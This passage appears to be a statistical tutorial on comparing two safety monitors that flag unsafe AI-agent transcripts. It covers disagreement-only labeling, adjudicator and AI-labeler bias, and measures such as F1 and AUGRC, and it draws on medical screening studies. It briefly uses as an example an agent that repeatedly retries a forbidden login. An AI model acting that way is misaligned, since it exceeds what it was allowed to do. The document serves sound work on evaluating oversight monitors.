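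Santander, Reuvers and colleagues (2026), in *Consented Universal Newborn Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection*, ran into this problem in Ontario. They compared a saliva test with the existing blood test for a viral infection that can cause hearing loss. They calculated that they needed 140 infected newborns to detect a 10% improvement in sensitivity with 80% power, which meant recruiting at least 34,354 newborns. They got usable results from both tests for 39,047. But only 39 of the newborns who screened positive had a confirmatory urine test within 21 days of birth, and 24 of those were infected. The saliva test caught 2 infections that the blood test missed and missed none that the blood test caught, which gives an exact p-value of 0.5.

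A result that barely reaches significance may also easily fail to replicate. If B's true lead were just large enough to give p = 0.05, a second batch of the same size would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. If the true split were 60–30, the chance would be nearly 90%.

### When the monitors never disagree

Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, report a comparison with no discordant pairs. Their system, SAFE-AI, looks for errors in giving epinephrine to children in cardiac arrest. A language model extracts facts such as the child's weight and the dose from an ambulance crew's chart, and fixed rules then decide whether there was an error. They tested it on 300 charts against a version in which the language model also made the decisions. For both overdoses and delays, they report no charts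 that only one system got right, which they interpret as "identical outcomes".

With no discordant pairs, the chi-square formula divides zero by zero. Fagerland and colleagues and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion* both set the p-value to 1 in this case. This value doesn't show that the systems work, because two systems that agree on every chart also share all of their mistakes. Trujillo and colleagues report that SAFE-AI was 85% accurate on overdoses and caught 79% of them. If SAFE-AI really matched the other version on every chart, both would be wrong about the same 15% of charts and miss the same 21% of overdoses.

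However, the published numbers can't all be right. The study gives the other version an accuracy of 72% on overdoses, and two systems with different accuracies on the same charts must have some discordant pairs. A gap of 13 points on 300 charts requires at least about 39 discordant pairs. The study is therefore poor evidence about how the two systems compare, but the reasoning holds for any two systems that never disagree. If A and B had given the same verdict on all 100,000 transcripts, the p-value would be 1 whether they had both missed a thousand unsafe transcripts or none.

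### Intervals and acceptable margins

A p-value shows whether luck could plausibly explain B's lead, but the developer also needs to know how large the lead is likely to be. If the disagreement counts b and c are small compared with the whole batch, an approximate 95% confidence interval for their difference is (b − c) ± 1.96√(b + c). In traffic like this, B would therefore catch 11 to 49 more unsafe transcripts per 100,000 than A, and raise 118 to 222 more false alarms.

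This interval is unreliable for very small counts. For a 5–0 split, it runs from 0.6 to 9.4, which excludes zero even though the exact p-value is above 0.05. Statistical packages offer better methods, such as the score-based intervals in ratesci's *paired contrasts*.

B's gain in sensitivity and the interval around it both depend on the total number of unsafe transcripts. The interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points if there are 500, and from 0.6 to 2.4 if there are 2,000. The p-value is the same in both cases.

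Sometimes a developer only needs the new monitor to be not much worse than the old one, for example when the new one uses less compute. A nonsignificant difference does not establish this, since a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two monitors. The developer should set a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. This is called a non-inferiority test. The interval for B's extra false alarms ends at 222 per 100,000 transcripts, so B passes if the margin is 250 but fails if it is 200, even though B raised only 170 extra false alarms in the batch.

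Stating the margin as a count matters when the developer has labels only for the disagreements, because the total number of unsafe transcripts is then unknown. Suppose a cheaper monitor and A split 80 unsafe disagreements 40–40. The interval for the difference is plus or minus 17.5 catches. If the developer would accept a loss of 2 percentage points of sensitivity, the cheaper monitor fails if the batch contains 500 unsafe transcripts, because 17.5 is 3.5% of them, but passes if it contains 2,000, because 17.5 is then only 0.9%.

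### An interval for extra false alarms per extra catch

The break-even ratio of about 5.7 extra false alarms per extra catch is only an estimate for future traffic. Chock and colleagues derived a 95% confidence interval for this ratio, and Santander and colleagues applied it to their newborn screening tests. The saliva test had 12 more false positives than the blood test and caught 2 more infections, a ratio of 6 with an interval from 1.32 to 27.28.

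The following calculation reproduces the intervals they published. Let *U* be the number of unsafe disagreements, *u* the lead in catches, *F* the number of safe disagreements and *f* the excess of false alarms. Multiply and divide the ratio *f*/*u* by

exp(1.96 × √(*U*/*u*² + *F*/*f*²)).

For A and B, with *U* = 90, *u* = 30, *F* = 710 and *f* = 170, this factor is about 2.0, so the interval runs from 2.8 to 11.3. An engineer who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms can choose B with some confidence. An engineer who thinks a miss is as bad as 8 false alarms should also lean toward B, but a different batch could easily have made A look better.

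The interval for extra false positives per extra catch is meaningful only if the extra catches are not due to chance. In Ontario, they may have been. The 95% interval for the saliva test's sensitivity divided by the blood test's ran from 0.97 to 1.23, so the two tests could be equally sensitive. In that case, the number of extra false positives per extra catch would have no upper limit, but the published interval stops at 27. A developer should check that one monitor catches significantly more than the other before looking at the ratio of extra false positives to extra catches.

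Even when the lead is significant, the upper end of the interval may be too low. A more direct method is to choose how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, then calculate an interval for the total harm. If a miss is as bad as 12 false alarms, replacing A with B avoids as much harm as 12 × 30 − 170 = 190 false alarms, plus or minus 229. B might therefore do more harm than A, although 12 lies outside the interval from 2.8 to 11.3. Repeating this for other values gives a range of about 3 to 15 in which the data don't clearly favor either monitor. At 20, B comes out ahead on this method too.

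### Sampling disagreements and counting repeated cases

If 800 disagreements are too many to label, reviewers can label a random sample and apply the same tests, but the tests will have less power. With 200 labels and the same proportions, the unsafe disagreements would split about 15 to 7 or 15 to 8, and the exact p-value would be between 0.13 and 0.21.

If reviewers label a larger share of one monitor's flags than the other's, the analysis has to correct for it. Suppose they label all 300 transcripts that only A flagged but, to save time, only 100 of the 500 that only B flagged. They would find about 30 unsafe transcripts for A and 12 for B. McNemar's test on these counts wrongly favors A, with a p-value below 0.01. Because reviewers labeled only one in five of B's transcripts, B's count has to be multiplied by five, which gives an estimate of 60 for B against 30 for A. The interval for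 B's lead is now about −4 to 64, so with half as many labels the developer no longer has a significant result.

Repeated cases are a more serious problem for monitors of AI agents, because one agent may do the same thing many times, while the test treats disagreements as independent. If 25 of the 60 unsafe transcripts that only B caught came from a single agent run that kept retrying the same forbidden login, they are one piece of evidence that B recognizes this behavior, not 25. Counting them as one case changes the split from 60–30 to 36–30 and raises the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.5.

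Such clustering can greatly increase the number of cases needed. On a benchmark with questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to establish the difference between one pair of models if the questions were independent. But the difference came mostly from particular subjects, and correcting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark's 12,032. The correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and r is the correlation within clusters. If the disagreements came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.25, the developer would need twice as many disagreements, and the chi-square for B's lead would fall from 10 to 5 (p = 0.025).

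A developer can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling instead of using the formula. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), on AI-written data analysis code, draws whole queries at random 4,000 times, keeping each query's results together, because resampling individual results would understate the uncertainty. A developer comparing monitors would draw whole users or agent runs. Repeated runs of a monitor on one transcript also need to be kept together, because they show how consistent the monitor is but add no new cases.

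If reviewers check the p-value every week and stop once it falls below 0.05, they are more likely to get a significant result by chance. Tests designed for continuous checking exist, but they need more data, about 2.15 times as much in Kotawala's example. Reviewers need fewer labels if they decide in advance how many disagreements to label.

### When the adjudicators make mistakes

The tests so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose instead that the adjudicators call a share α of safe transcripts unsafe and a share β of unsafe transcripts safe. Of the 500 transcripts that only B flagged, they would label 60(1 − β) + 440α unsafe. Of the 300 that only A flagged, they would label 30(1 − β) + 270α unsafe. B's apparent lead in catches is the difference:

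30(1 − β) + 170α.

If α is 5% and β is 10%, the reviewers label 76 transcripts unsafe for B and about 40.5 for A. The errors make the result look stronger, because B's lead looks like 35.5 instead of 30 and the p-value falls from 0.0016 to 0.001. B also appears to raise only 4.6 extra false alarms for each extra catch, instead of 5.7.

Adjudicators' false alarms favor the monitor that flags more, because it flags more safe transcripts, which adjudicators can mistake for catches. If each monitor caught 30 unsafe transcripts that the other missed, but B had 200 more flags, B would appear to lead by 200α despite having no real advantage. With a false-alarm rate α of 15% and a miss rate β of 10%, B would seem to catch 30 more unsafe transcripts, with a p-value of 0.02.

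More labels don't solve this. In the same situation with α at 5%, B's false lead is 10 per 100,000 transcripts, which isn't significant (p = 0.29). In a batch of a million transcripts, the false lead is 100 and the p-value falls to about 0.001. *The ellipse of insignificance* describes a similar effect in cancer screening. In its example, two hypothetical cities have the same rate of precancerous disease (20 cases per 1,000 people) but use tests with different error rates, and the difference in their results has a p-value below 0.00001.

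If B flagged fewer transcripts than A, these mistakes would hide B's advantage. Suppose that B alone flagged 300 transcripts, 60 of them unsafe, and A alone flagged 500, 30 of them unsafe. With β at 10%, B's lead would disappear at an α of about 12%, and at a higher α, A would seem to catch more unsafe transcripts.

Error rates of this size are plausible for difficult cases. In Trujillo and colleagues' study, two trained physicians independently reviewed each chart and disagreed on 28 of the 300 (9.3%) before reaching a consensus. When they disagreed about whether a crew should have given the drug, the case was often close to a ten-minute cutoff. Transcripts on which two monitors disagree are probably also more borderline than average, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary transcripts may understate their error rate on these.

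The developer can estimate α and β by giving reviewers some transcripts that a more careful panel has already labeled. It can then subtract 200α from B's apparent lead and divide by 1 − α − β. In the example, (35.5 − 10)/0.85 recovers the true lead of 30. The correction needs an accurate α, since an error of one percentage point in α shifts the estimated lead by about two catches.

### Blinding and AI adjudicators

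The correction also assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on both monitors' flags. That may not hold if they know which monitor raised each flag. A team that has spent months building B may accept its doubtful flags more readily. If its reviewers wrongly accepted 10% of the 440 false alarms that only B raised and made no other mistakes, B would be credited with 44 catches it didn't make, more than its real lead.

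Blinding reduces this risk. Reviewers should see the transcripts in random order, without the monitors' names, scores or written explanations. The developer can also mix in transcripts on which the monitors agree, so reviewers cannot assume that exactly one monitor flagged each transcript. Santander and colleagues did not blind the scientists who classified the screening results or the clinicians who followed up the newborns, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

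When the explanations are hidden, a reviewer may overlook the one harmful action that the monitor flagged in a very long transcript, which raises β. A compromise is to highlight the relevant passage without revealing which monitor flagged it or why. Blinding also doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers make equally often for both monitors, so B would still benefit from having more flags.

Developers may want a language model to do the labeling instead, since it could read 800 transcripts much faster than a person. But it may make the same mistakes as one of the monitors, especially if the labeler and that monitor use the same underlying model. Discrepant analysis in medicine, which uses a further test to settle disagreements between two tests, has the same weakness when the further test resembles one of them.

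Suppose an AI adjudicator repeats 20% of B's errors on the disagreements and is otherwise always right. It labels as unsafe 88 of the 440 safe transcripts that only B flagged, and it labels as safe 6 of the 30 unsafe transcripts that only A caught. B's apparent lead in catches rises from 30 to 124. B now seems to be right on 424 disagreements and A on 376, although the true numbers are 330 and 470. Repeating 15% of B's errors is enough to make B seem right more often than A.

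A model from a different company may share fewer of B's errors, but the developer shouldn't assume so. The developer should have people label a random sample of the disagreements without seeing the AI's labels, then compare the AI's mistakes on transcripts that only A flagged with those on transcripts that only B flagged. A developer who checks only the AI's overall accuracy could miss the problem. In the example, the AI adjudicator labels 88% of the disagreements correctly but still ranks the two monitors in the wrong order.

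## Proofs and replayed comparisons: measures that agreed cases can reverse

B catches 30 more unsafe transcripts than A and raises 170 more false alarms, whatever the labels on the agreed cases are. But researchers often compare safety monitors on other measures. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, reports accuracy and F1. On one of its sets of agent transcripts, Qwen3-Guard has higher accuracy than LlamaGuard3-8B (53.2% against 47.9%) but a lower F1 (7.3 against 16.4 out of 100).

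Labeling only the disagreements does not always determine which monitor scores higher on F1, precision, balanced accuracy or any measure that depends on how a monitor ranks its cases.

### Precision

Precision is the share of a monitor's flagged transcripts that are unsafe. Monitor A flagged 700 transcripts, of which 30 + t are unsafe, and monitor B flagged 900, of which 60 + t are unsafe.

| Unsafe cases among the 400 both flagged (t) | A's precision | B's precision |
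|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| 75 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 200 | 32.9% | 28.9% |
| 400 | 61.4% | 51.1% |

B has the higher precision if t is below 75, and A does if t is above 75. B raises 200 more flags than A and catches 30 more unsafe transcripts, so on balance 15% of its extra flags are unsafe. Adding flags at that rate raises a monitor's precision if it is below 15% and lowers it if it is above 15%.

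A is probably ahead here, since that requires only 19% of the 400 jointly flagged transcripts to be unsafe. Of the transcripts that only A flagged, 10% were unsafe, as were 12% of those that only B flagged, and two flags are usually stronger evidence than one. The developer could settle the question by labeling the 400, because precision does not depend on s.

High precision is not enough to make a good monitor. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, warns that a monitor can achieve it by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, Qwen3Guard-4B had a precision of 1.00, meaning all of its flags were correct, but caught less than 1% of the unsafe cases.

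### F1

F1 is meant to prevent this by averaging precision and sensitivity in a way that stays low if either is low (the harmonic mean). *DreamGuard* (2026) applies it to whole agent transcripts, counting a transcript as flagged if the monitor objects to any step. An equivalent formula is easier to work with here:

F1 = 2 × unsafe cases caught / (all unsafe cases + all flags).

A's F1 is therefore 2(30 + t)/(790 + t + s) and B's is 2(60 + t)/(990 + t + s). The table shows what happens if 300 of the 400 jointly flagged transcripts are unsafe.

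| Shared misses (s) | A's F1 | B's F1 | Higher F1 | Break-even false alarms per extra catch |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 | A | 2.3 |
| 1,110 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie | 5.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.17 | B | 11.4 |

The winner changes when the monitors share 1,110 misses, about 1.1% of the transcripts that both cleared. Nobody has read any of those transcripts.

The last column shows why. A replacement for A improves on its F1 only if it raises fewer than 2/F1 − 1 extra false alarms for each extra catch, where F1 is A's score. B raises about 5.7 per extra catch, so its F1 is lower than A's if there are no shared misses but higher if there are 3,000, even though its extra catches and false alarms are the same in both cases. A developer that has decided how many false alarms are as bad as one miss has little reason to change that decision because of the number of shared misses, which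 is an argument for comparing total harm instead of F1.

### Checking whether the F1 winner is settled

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give a test for whether the missing labels could change the F1 winner. As before, A alone flags *a* cases, of which *u* are unsafe, and B alone flags *b*, of which *v* are unsafe. Let *g* be the number that both flag, and let *d* = *u* − *v*. A has the higher F1 when the following expression is positive, and B when it is negative:

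S = *d*(*u* + *v* + *g*) + *ub* − *va* + *d* × s + (*d* + *b* − *a*) × t.

For A and B this simplifies to 170t − 30s − 17,700.

The proof starts with A's F1 minus B's, written over a common denominator. The denominator is positive (except in the trivial case where a monitor flags nothing and nothing is unsafe), so the difference has the same sign as the numerator. When the numerator is multiplied out, t times the total number of unsafe cases appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two terms cancel. This leaves a constant plus fixed multiples of s and t. Such an expression reaches its highest and lowest values when s and t are each as large or as small as possible, so the developer needs to check only those combinations.

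In the example, S is highest, at 50,300, when t is 400 and s is 0, and lowest, at about −3 million, when t is 0 and s is 98,800. Because S can be positive or negative, the 800 labels don't determine which monitor wins. No other analysis of the same labels could settle this without further assumptions, because t and s can be any pair of whole numbers in these ranges.

By the formula, B wins if either t is 104 or less or the monitors share at least 1,677 misses. A can win only if neither condition holds.

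Knowing the total number of unsafe cases may not help. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers and ten items, exactly four of which are positive (the equivalent of unsafe). The classifiers disagree on three items. The first calls all three positive and the second calls all three negative, and only one is in fact positive. Both call another three items positive and the remaining four negative. That leaves three positives to place among the items on which they agree:

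- If all three are among the items that both called negative, the first classifier's F1 is 0.20 and the second's is 0.
- If they are the three items that both called positive, the first classifier's F1 is 0.80 and the second's is about 0.86.

The same is true of A and B. If the batch contains 1,000 unsafe transcripts, A has the higher F1 when more than 225 of them were flagged by both monitors, and B does when fewer were. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues note that this does not count against the method Musgrove and colleagues used on heart recordings, which also assumed that the old model's error rates were known.

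The problem disappears if both monitors flag the same number of cases. The monitor that catches more on the disagreements then has higher precision and higher F1, whatever the missing labels are. Only the size of the F1 lead remains unknown. This is another reason to match the two thresholds before labeling starts.

### Balanced accuracy

Once the disagreements are labeled, which monitor wins on balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and the share of safe cases cleared) depends only on how many unsafe cases the batch contains. Unlike with F1, it doesn't matter whether both monitors flagged the other unsafe cases or both cleared them. B wins if less than 15% of the transcripts are unsafe, which is the same as the net share of B's extra flags that are unsafe.

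All the measures so far compare this 15% with a cutoff, and they differ only in the cutoff. B does better on a measure if 15% is above its cutoff in the table.

| Measure | Cutoff | Unlabeled cases that affect the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | None |
| Total harm, if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | About 5% | None |
| Precision | A's precision | Agreed-flagged |
| F1 | Half of A's F1 | Agreed-flagged and agreed-clear |
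| Balanced accuracy | Share of all transcripts that are unsafe | Agreed-flagged and agreed-clear |

Missing labels matter less for balanced accuracy than for precision and F1. Monitor A would have the higher balanced accuracy only if at least 15% of the traffic were unsafe, which a developer can usually rule out. For precision and F1, the cutoffs are plausible shares of unsafe traffic, so either monitor could score higher.

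### How often the winner stayed open in 3,200 comparisons

To find out how often this happens with real classifiers, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed old comparisons for which they had all the labels. They hid the labels, revealed only those for cases where the classifiers disagreed, and calculated which F1 results were still possible.

The predictions came from an earlier study by the same group, *Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether classifiers based on quantum computing methods were more accurate than ordinary ones. The study compared one quantum-based classifier with up to 115 ordinary ones on each of 36 batches of 500 cases.

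In the earlier study, accuracy is much easier to bound than F1. The accuracies of two classifiers cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree, so we know before anyone labels a case that the gap between A and B is at most 0.8 percentage points. Even after reviewers have labeled all 800 disagreements, the F1 gap could still be anywhere from 0.061 in A's favor to 0.045 in B's.

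The researchers used 8 of the 36 batches as a pilot and kept 28 for the main analysis. In those 28, with only the disagreements labeled, the missing labels could still give either classifier a lead of at least 0.01 in an average of 20.5% of the comparisons. Revealing the exact number of positive cases cut this to 10.5%. These percentages measure how often a reversal was possible, not how often someone relying on the labels would have made the wrong choice.

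Many developers won't care about an F1 difference as small as 0.01. They can stop labeling once one classifier's F1 is certain to be at most 0.01 below the other's, even if it is still unclear which is better. Across all 36 batches, this greatly reduced the number of labels.

| Labels per batch of 500 | Exact winner | Within 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|
| On disagreements | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| On agreed cases | 66.7 | 20.1 |
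| Total | 121.2 | 74.6 |

The totals are for audits that start with the kind of agreed case that affects S more. With agreed cases in random order, meeting the 0.01 tolerance took about 90 labels. In about 5% of all replays, the rule picked the classifier with the lower F1, but the difference in F1 was never more than 0.0093, which satisfies the guarantee.

The tolerance makes an even larger difference for A and B. Suppose reviewers label the 400 transcripts that both monitors flagged and find that 300 are unsafe. To prove that A has the higher F1, they would have to show that the monitors share fewer than 1,110 misses. Even if every transcript they opened was safe, they would have to read all but 1,109 of the 98,800, because the unread ones might all be unsafe. With a tolerance of 0.01, they can choose A without reading any of the 98,800, because A's F1 is at most 0.0065 below B's for every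 possible s.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because A's largest possible shortfall occurs at about 3,400 shared misses, when both scores are near 0.15. The scores are then close mainly because both monitors miss most of the unsafe transcripts. A developer that sets a tolerance for F1 should therefore also check how low the scores might be.

The replay's percentages may not apply to monitors either. A and B disagree on a much smaller share of cases than the classifiers did, so reviewers leave far more cases unlabeled for each one they label.

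### When the order of the cases matters

Some monitors also score cases to determine which ones people read first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding to it. Claude judges whether the request may be harmful and gives a priority score for human review. If two such monitors flagged the same transcripts but ranked them differently, there would be no disagreements to label.

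Kuboyama studies a related problem in selective prediction, where a system accepts a classifier's most confident predictions first and less confident ones later or not at all. A confident error is worse because the system accepts it early. Kuboyama scores classifiers by the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), where lower is better. The curve plots the errors accepted so far, as a share of all cases, as the system accepts more predictions. With *n* cases, an error in position *r*, counting from zero, adds (*n* − *r* − ½)/*n*² to the area.

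Two cases are enough to show how this measure differs from accuracy. Suppose A and B both clear two transcripts, but A is more confident about the first and B about the second. An error in a monitor's more confident verdict adds 3/8 to its score, and an error in its less confident verdict adds 1/8.

| Truly unsafe | A's AUGRC | B's AUGRC | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First transcript only | 3/8 | 1/8 | B |
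| Second transcript only | 1/8 | 3/8 | A |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |

The monitors give the same verdicts, so their accuracy is always equal. Either can still be better on AUGRC, depending on labels that are not collected in a disagreement-only comparison. The agreed cases cancel when comparing accuracy but not AUGRC, because the same mistake affects the two monitors' AUGRC by different amounts.

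In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons, labeling the disagreements always identified the most accurate classifier but never the one with the best AUGRC. In every comparison, different ways of filling in the missing labels made different classifiers the sole winner on AUGRC. Proving which one had won required labeling a further 41–42% of the pool, even for someone who knew in advance which labels would be most useful.

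The result was nearly the same when Kuboyama built the classifiers differently, with labels on the disagreements leaving 53 of 54 comparisons unresolved. But the standard is strict, because a comparison counts as unresolved if any reversal is possible, however unlikely.

Kuboyama also compared confidence measures for the same image classifier. An image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 ranks above one with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 by highest probability, but below it by the gap between the top two. The predicted class is the same under either measure, so comparing accuracy needs no labels. In ten such comparisons, finding the best confidence measure required labeling 68–91% of 10,000 images. Accepting a measure whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to 50–67%.

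The same problem arises when people review flagged transcripts. Suppose 200 of the 400 transcripts that both monitors flagged are unsafe, and reviewers have time to read only 100 of the 400 today. If A's scores put 80 unsafe transcripts in the first 100 and B's put 50 there, reviewers would read 30 more unsafe transcripts by following A's order. The labels on the 800 disagreements would be the same if B's scores had put 80 there and A's had put 50.

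A developer can avoid this problem if it knows how many transcripts people will read. If reviewers read exactly 500 from each batch, the developer can treat each monitor's 500 highest-scoring transcripts as its flags, and label only those that are in one monitor's top 500 but not the other's. Both monitors then flag the same number, so the one that catches more also has the higher precision and F1. This works only if the order within the 500 doesn't matter. If an agent could do further damage while its transcript waits to be read, the developer also needs labels on the transcripts in both lists.

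### The worst type of task

Agreed cases can also reverse a comparison of each monitor's worst type of task, as in the earlier example with coding and office work. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* argues this with an example of two classifiers and two groups. On the disagreements, the first classifier is wrong 25% of the time in group 1 and 33% in group 2, while the second is wrong 34% and 0% of the time. The first looks slightly better when each is judged by its worse group, at 33% against 34%. But if disagreements make up half of each group, and on the agreed half both classifiers are always right in group 1 and wrong 50% of the time in group 2, the second has the lower worst-group error by about 17 percentage points.

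These numbers can't occur. When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so their error rates on the disagreements must add up to 100% in each group. The argument still holds with numbers that add up to 100%, such as those for A and B in coding and office work.

Each monitor's total errors are its errors on the disagreements plus the errors both monitors share, which number *x* in coding and *y* in office work. A's worst total is then the larger of 230 + *x* and 100 + *y*, and B's is the larger of 170 + *x* and 300 + *y*. B has the lower worst total if *x* exceeds *y* by more than 70, the two tie if the difference is exactly 70, and A has the lower worst total otherwise. Shared errors in coding could easily exceed those in office work by more than 70 if agents have more opportunities to do harm in coding, and labeling only the disagreements cannot show whether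 they do.

*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* addresses this problem by estimating how often the classifiers are wrong in each group when they agree. They make the same errors on those cases, so one estimate per group applies to every classifier.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees in both replays hold only for a fixed set of cases and fixed predictions, so retraining monitor B or changing its threshold would require a new calculation.

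They also require correct labels. The adjudication errors in the earlier example, which inflated B's lead in catches to 35.5, would raise the share of B's extra flags that appear unsafe from 15% to nearly 18%. B would then seem to win some comparisons in which A is really ahead on precision, F1 or balanced accuracy.

Finally, a result that the missing labels allow may still be very unlikely, as Fernández-Barrios and colleagues say about the extremes of their bounds. S reaches its lowest value only if all 98,800 agreed-clear transcripts are unsafe, which no developer would believe. But when t is 300, only 1,110 shared misses are enough to change which of A and B has the higher F1.

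In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) fill in the missing labels many times, using a model of what those labels are likely to be, and calculate precision, sensitivity and other measures each time. This gives a range of likely values for each measure, rather than all possible values. In their experiments, the ranges were generally about right even when the chance that a label was missing depended on the label itself. For A and B, the result would depend mostly on the model's estimate of s, but the 800 labels include no transcripts that both monitors cleared.

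## What studies of medical tests found

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. To confirm that a patient has cancer, a doctor may need to take a biopsy, which is hard to justify if the patient's screening tests were all negative. Researchers comparing two screening tests therefore often have correct labels for the patients who were positive on at least one test but none for those who were negative on both.

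A developer would get the equivalent labels by reading every transcript that A or B flagged, which includes the 800 disagreements and the 400 transcripts that both flagged. Reading those 400 would take one reviewer another 67 hours.

### Confirming every positive result

Researchers who follow up every positive result from either test know how many sick patients each test detected, but not how many sick patients there were, because both tests may have missed some. As with A and B, this unknown total cancels when they divide one test's sensitivity by the other's. The unknown number of healthy patients also cancels when they divide one false-positive rate by the other.

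*Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) recommends these two ratios for studies that confirm only positive results, because such studies can't directly estimate the sensitivities or false-positive rates themselves. Pepe draws an analogy with case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. A case-control study can show roughly how many times smoking multiplies the risk of a disease, but not how high the risk is.

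Suppose the reviewers read the 400 transcripts that both monitors flagged and find that 300 are unsafe, so t is 300.

| | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe transcripts flagged | 330 | 360 | 1.09 |
| Safe transcripts flagged | 370 | 540 | 1.46 |

B's sensitivity is 1.09 times A's, and its false-positive rate is 1.46 times A's. The sensitivity ratio is the same whether the number of cases both monitors miss is 10 or 1,710, but the sensitivities fall from 82.5% for A and 90% for B to 15.7% and 17.1%.

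False-positive rates are easier to estimate for monitors than for medical tests, because nearly all transcripts are safe. If at most 5% of the batch is unsafe, A's rate is between 0.37% and 0.39% and B's is between 0.54% and 0.57%. A developer with a limit of 0.5% could then accept A and reject B, which it couldn't do with labels on the disagreements alone.

Because both tests judge the same patients, researchers can use methods for matched data to calculate confidence intervals. A standard formula for the ratio of sensitivities multiplies and divides it by

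exp(1.96 × √(unsafe disagreements / (A's catches × B's catches))).

If the two monitors disagree on 90 unsafe cases and catch 330 and 360 respectively, the 95% interval for the ratio of their true-positive rates runs from 1.03 to 1.15. The same formula with false alarms in place of catches gives an interval of 1.30 to 1.64 for the ratio of false-positive rates.

The newborn screening study by Santander and colleagues in Ontario is a small real example, with 24 confirmed infections. The saliva test detected all 24 and the blood test 22, so the ratio of sensitivities was 1.09, which happens to be the same as for B and A. The formula reproduces the published interval of 0.97 to 1.23. Another 15 babies screened positive but were not infected. Since the saliva test had 12 more false positives than the blood test, its false-positive rate was either five or seven times as high, depending on how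 many of the 15 were positive on both tests.

These counts don't show how many infected babies both tests missed. If they both missed 2, the blood test's sensitivity would be 85% and the saliva test's would be 92%. If they both missed 24, the sensitivities would be 46% and 50%.

The ratios can also be wrong if researchers don't confirm every positive result. Some newborns in Ontario who tested positive had no timely confirmatory test, and the ratio is reliable only if the tests compared similarly on those babies and on the rest. A developer would have the same problem if its reviewers ran out of time and skipped the longest transcripts, since one monitor might do worse on those.

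### Running the second test only on positives

Giving everyone both tests can be expensive or unpleasant. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) studies a cheaper design. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the tests, and only those who test positive get the other test and the confirmatory procedure.

A developer could do the same by running A on half of the 100,000 transcripts and B on the other half, then running each monitor on the transcripts that the other one flagged. That would take about 100,800 monitor runs instead of 200,000. In the half where A ran first, A would flag about 165 unsafe transcripts, and B would also flag about 150 of those, or 90.9%. In the other half, B would flag about 180 unsafe transcripts, and A would also flag about 150 of those, or 83.3%. Dividing 90.9% by 83.3% gives 1.09 again.

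This works because each percentage is the rate at which both monitors catch an unsafe transcript, divided by one monitor's sensitivity. The shared rate cancels when the developer divides one percentage by the other.

The savings reduce statistical power. In the half that A reads first, the developer never sees the unsafe transcripts that only B would have flagged, and in the other half it never sees those that only A would have flagged. The developer would find about 45 of the 90 unsafe disagreements, and the p-value for B's higher sensitivity would rise from about 0.002 to about 0.04.

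A simpler design omits the second test and compares the number of cases detected in two groups of equal size. This works only if the disease is equally common among the people screened in each group, which may not be true if people know which test they will get. In IMPROVE, a trial of tests for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, some women collected their own samples and others had a health care provider do it. More women dropped out of the provider group, and women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease. The design with a second test avoids this bias because it uses only the women with confirmed disease in each group and compares the share of them that the other test also detects.

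Something similar could happen if B timed out on very long transcripts and those were unsafe more often than others. The method would handle that difference. But it also assumes that each test has the same sensitivity on the cases it reads as on the whole population, and that assumption would fail if long transcripts were also harder to judge.

Significance tests can also be unreliable when a condition is rare. In simulations with 5,000 people per group, of whom 1% were sick, the Wald test, a common significance test, wrongly indicated a difference up to 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When the people screened in one group were sick only half as often, the error rate reached 12.5%. Van de Ven and colleagues found that two alternatives, the score and likelihood ratio tests, controlled the error rate when everyone attended screening.

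### Discrepant analysis

When DNA-based tests for chlamydia appeared, researchers compared them with the existing method, growing the bacteria in a cell culture. Culture misses some infections, so when a new test correctly detected one of these, that result counted as a false positive.

Researchers tried to fix this with discrepant analysis. They ran a further test on specimens for which the new test and culture disagreed, often only those that were positive on the new test and negative on culture. They corrected the labels of those specimens, left the other labels unchanged, and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity. Most evaluations of chlamydia and gonorrhea tests came to use some version of this method.

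To see the problem with this method, suppose the new test is a coin toss, with heads counted as positive. Of 1,000 people, 100 are infected, and culture detects 80 of them with no false positives. The coin comes up heads for 40 of those 80, so its sensitivity measured against culture is 50%, which is correct. It also comes up heads for 10 of the 20 infected people whom culture missed. The researchers retest everyone who had heads and a negative culture, and find these 10 infections. The coin now seems to have detected 50 of 90 infections, a sensitivity of 56%.

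Nobody retests the 10 infected people with tails and a negative culture, because those two results agree. The retest can therefore add only infections that the coin "detected", not ones it missed.

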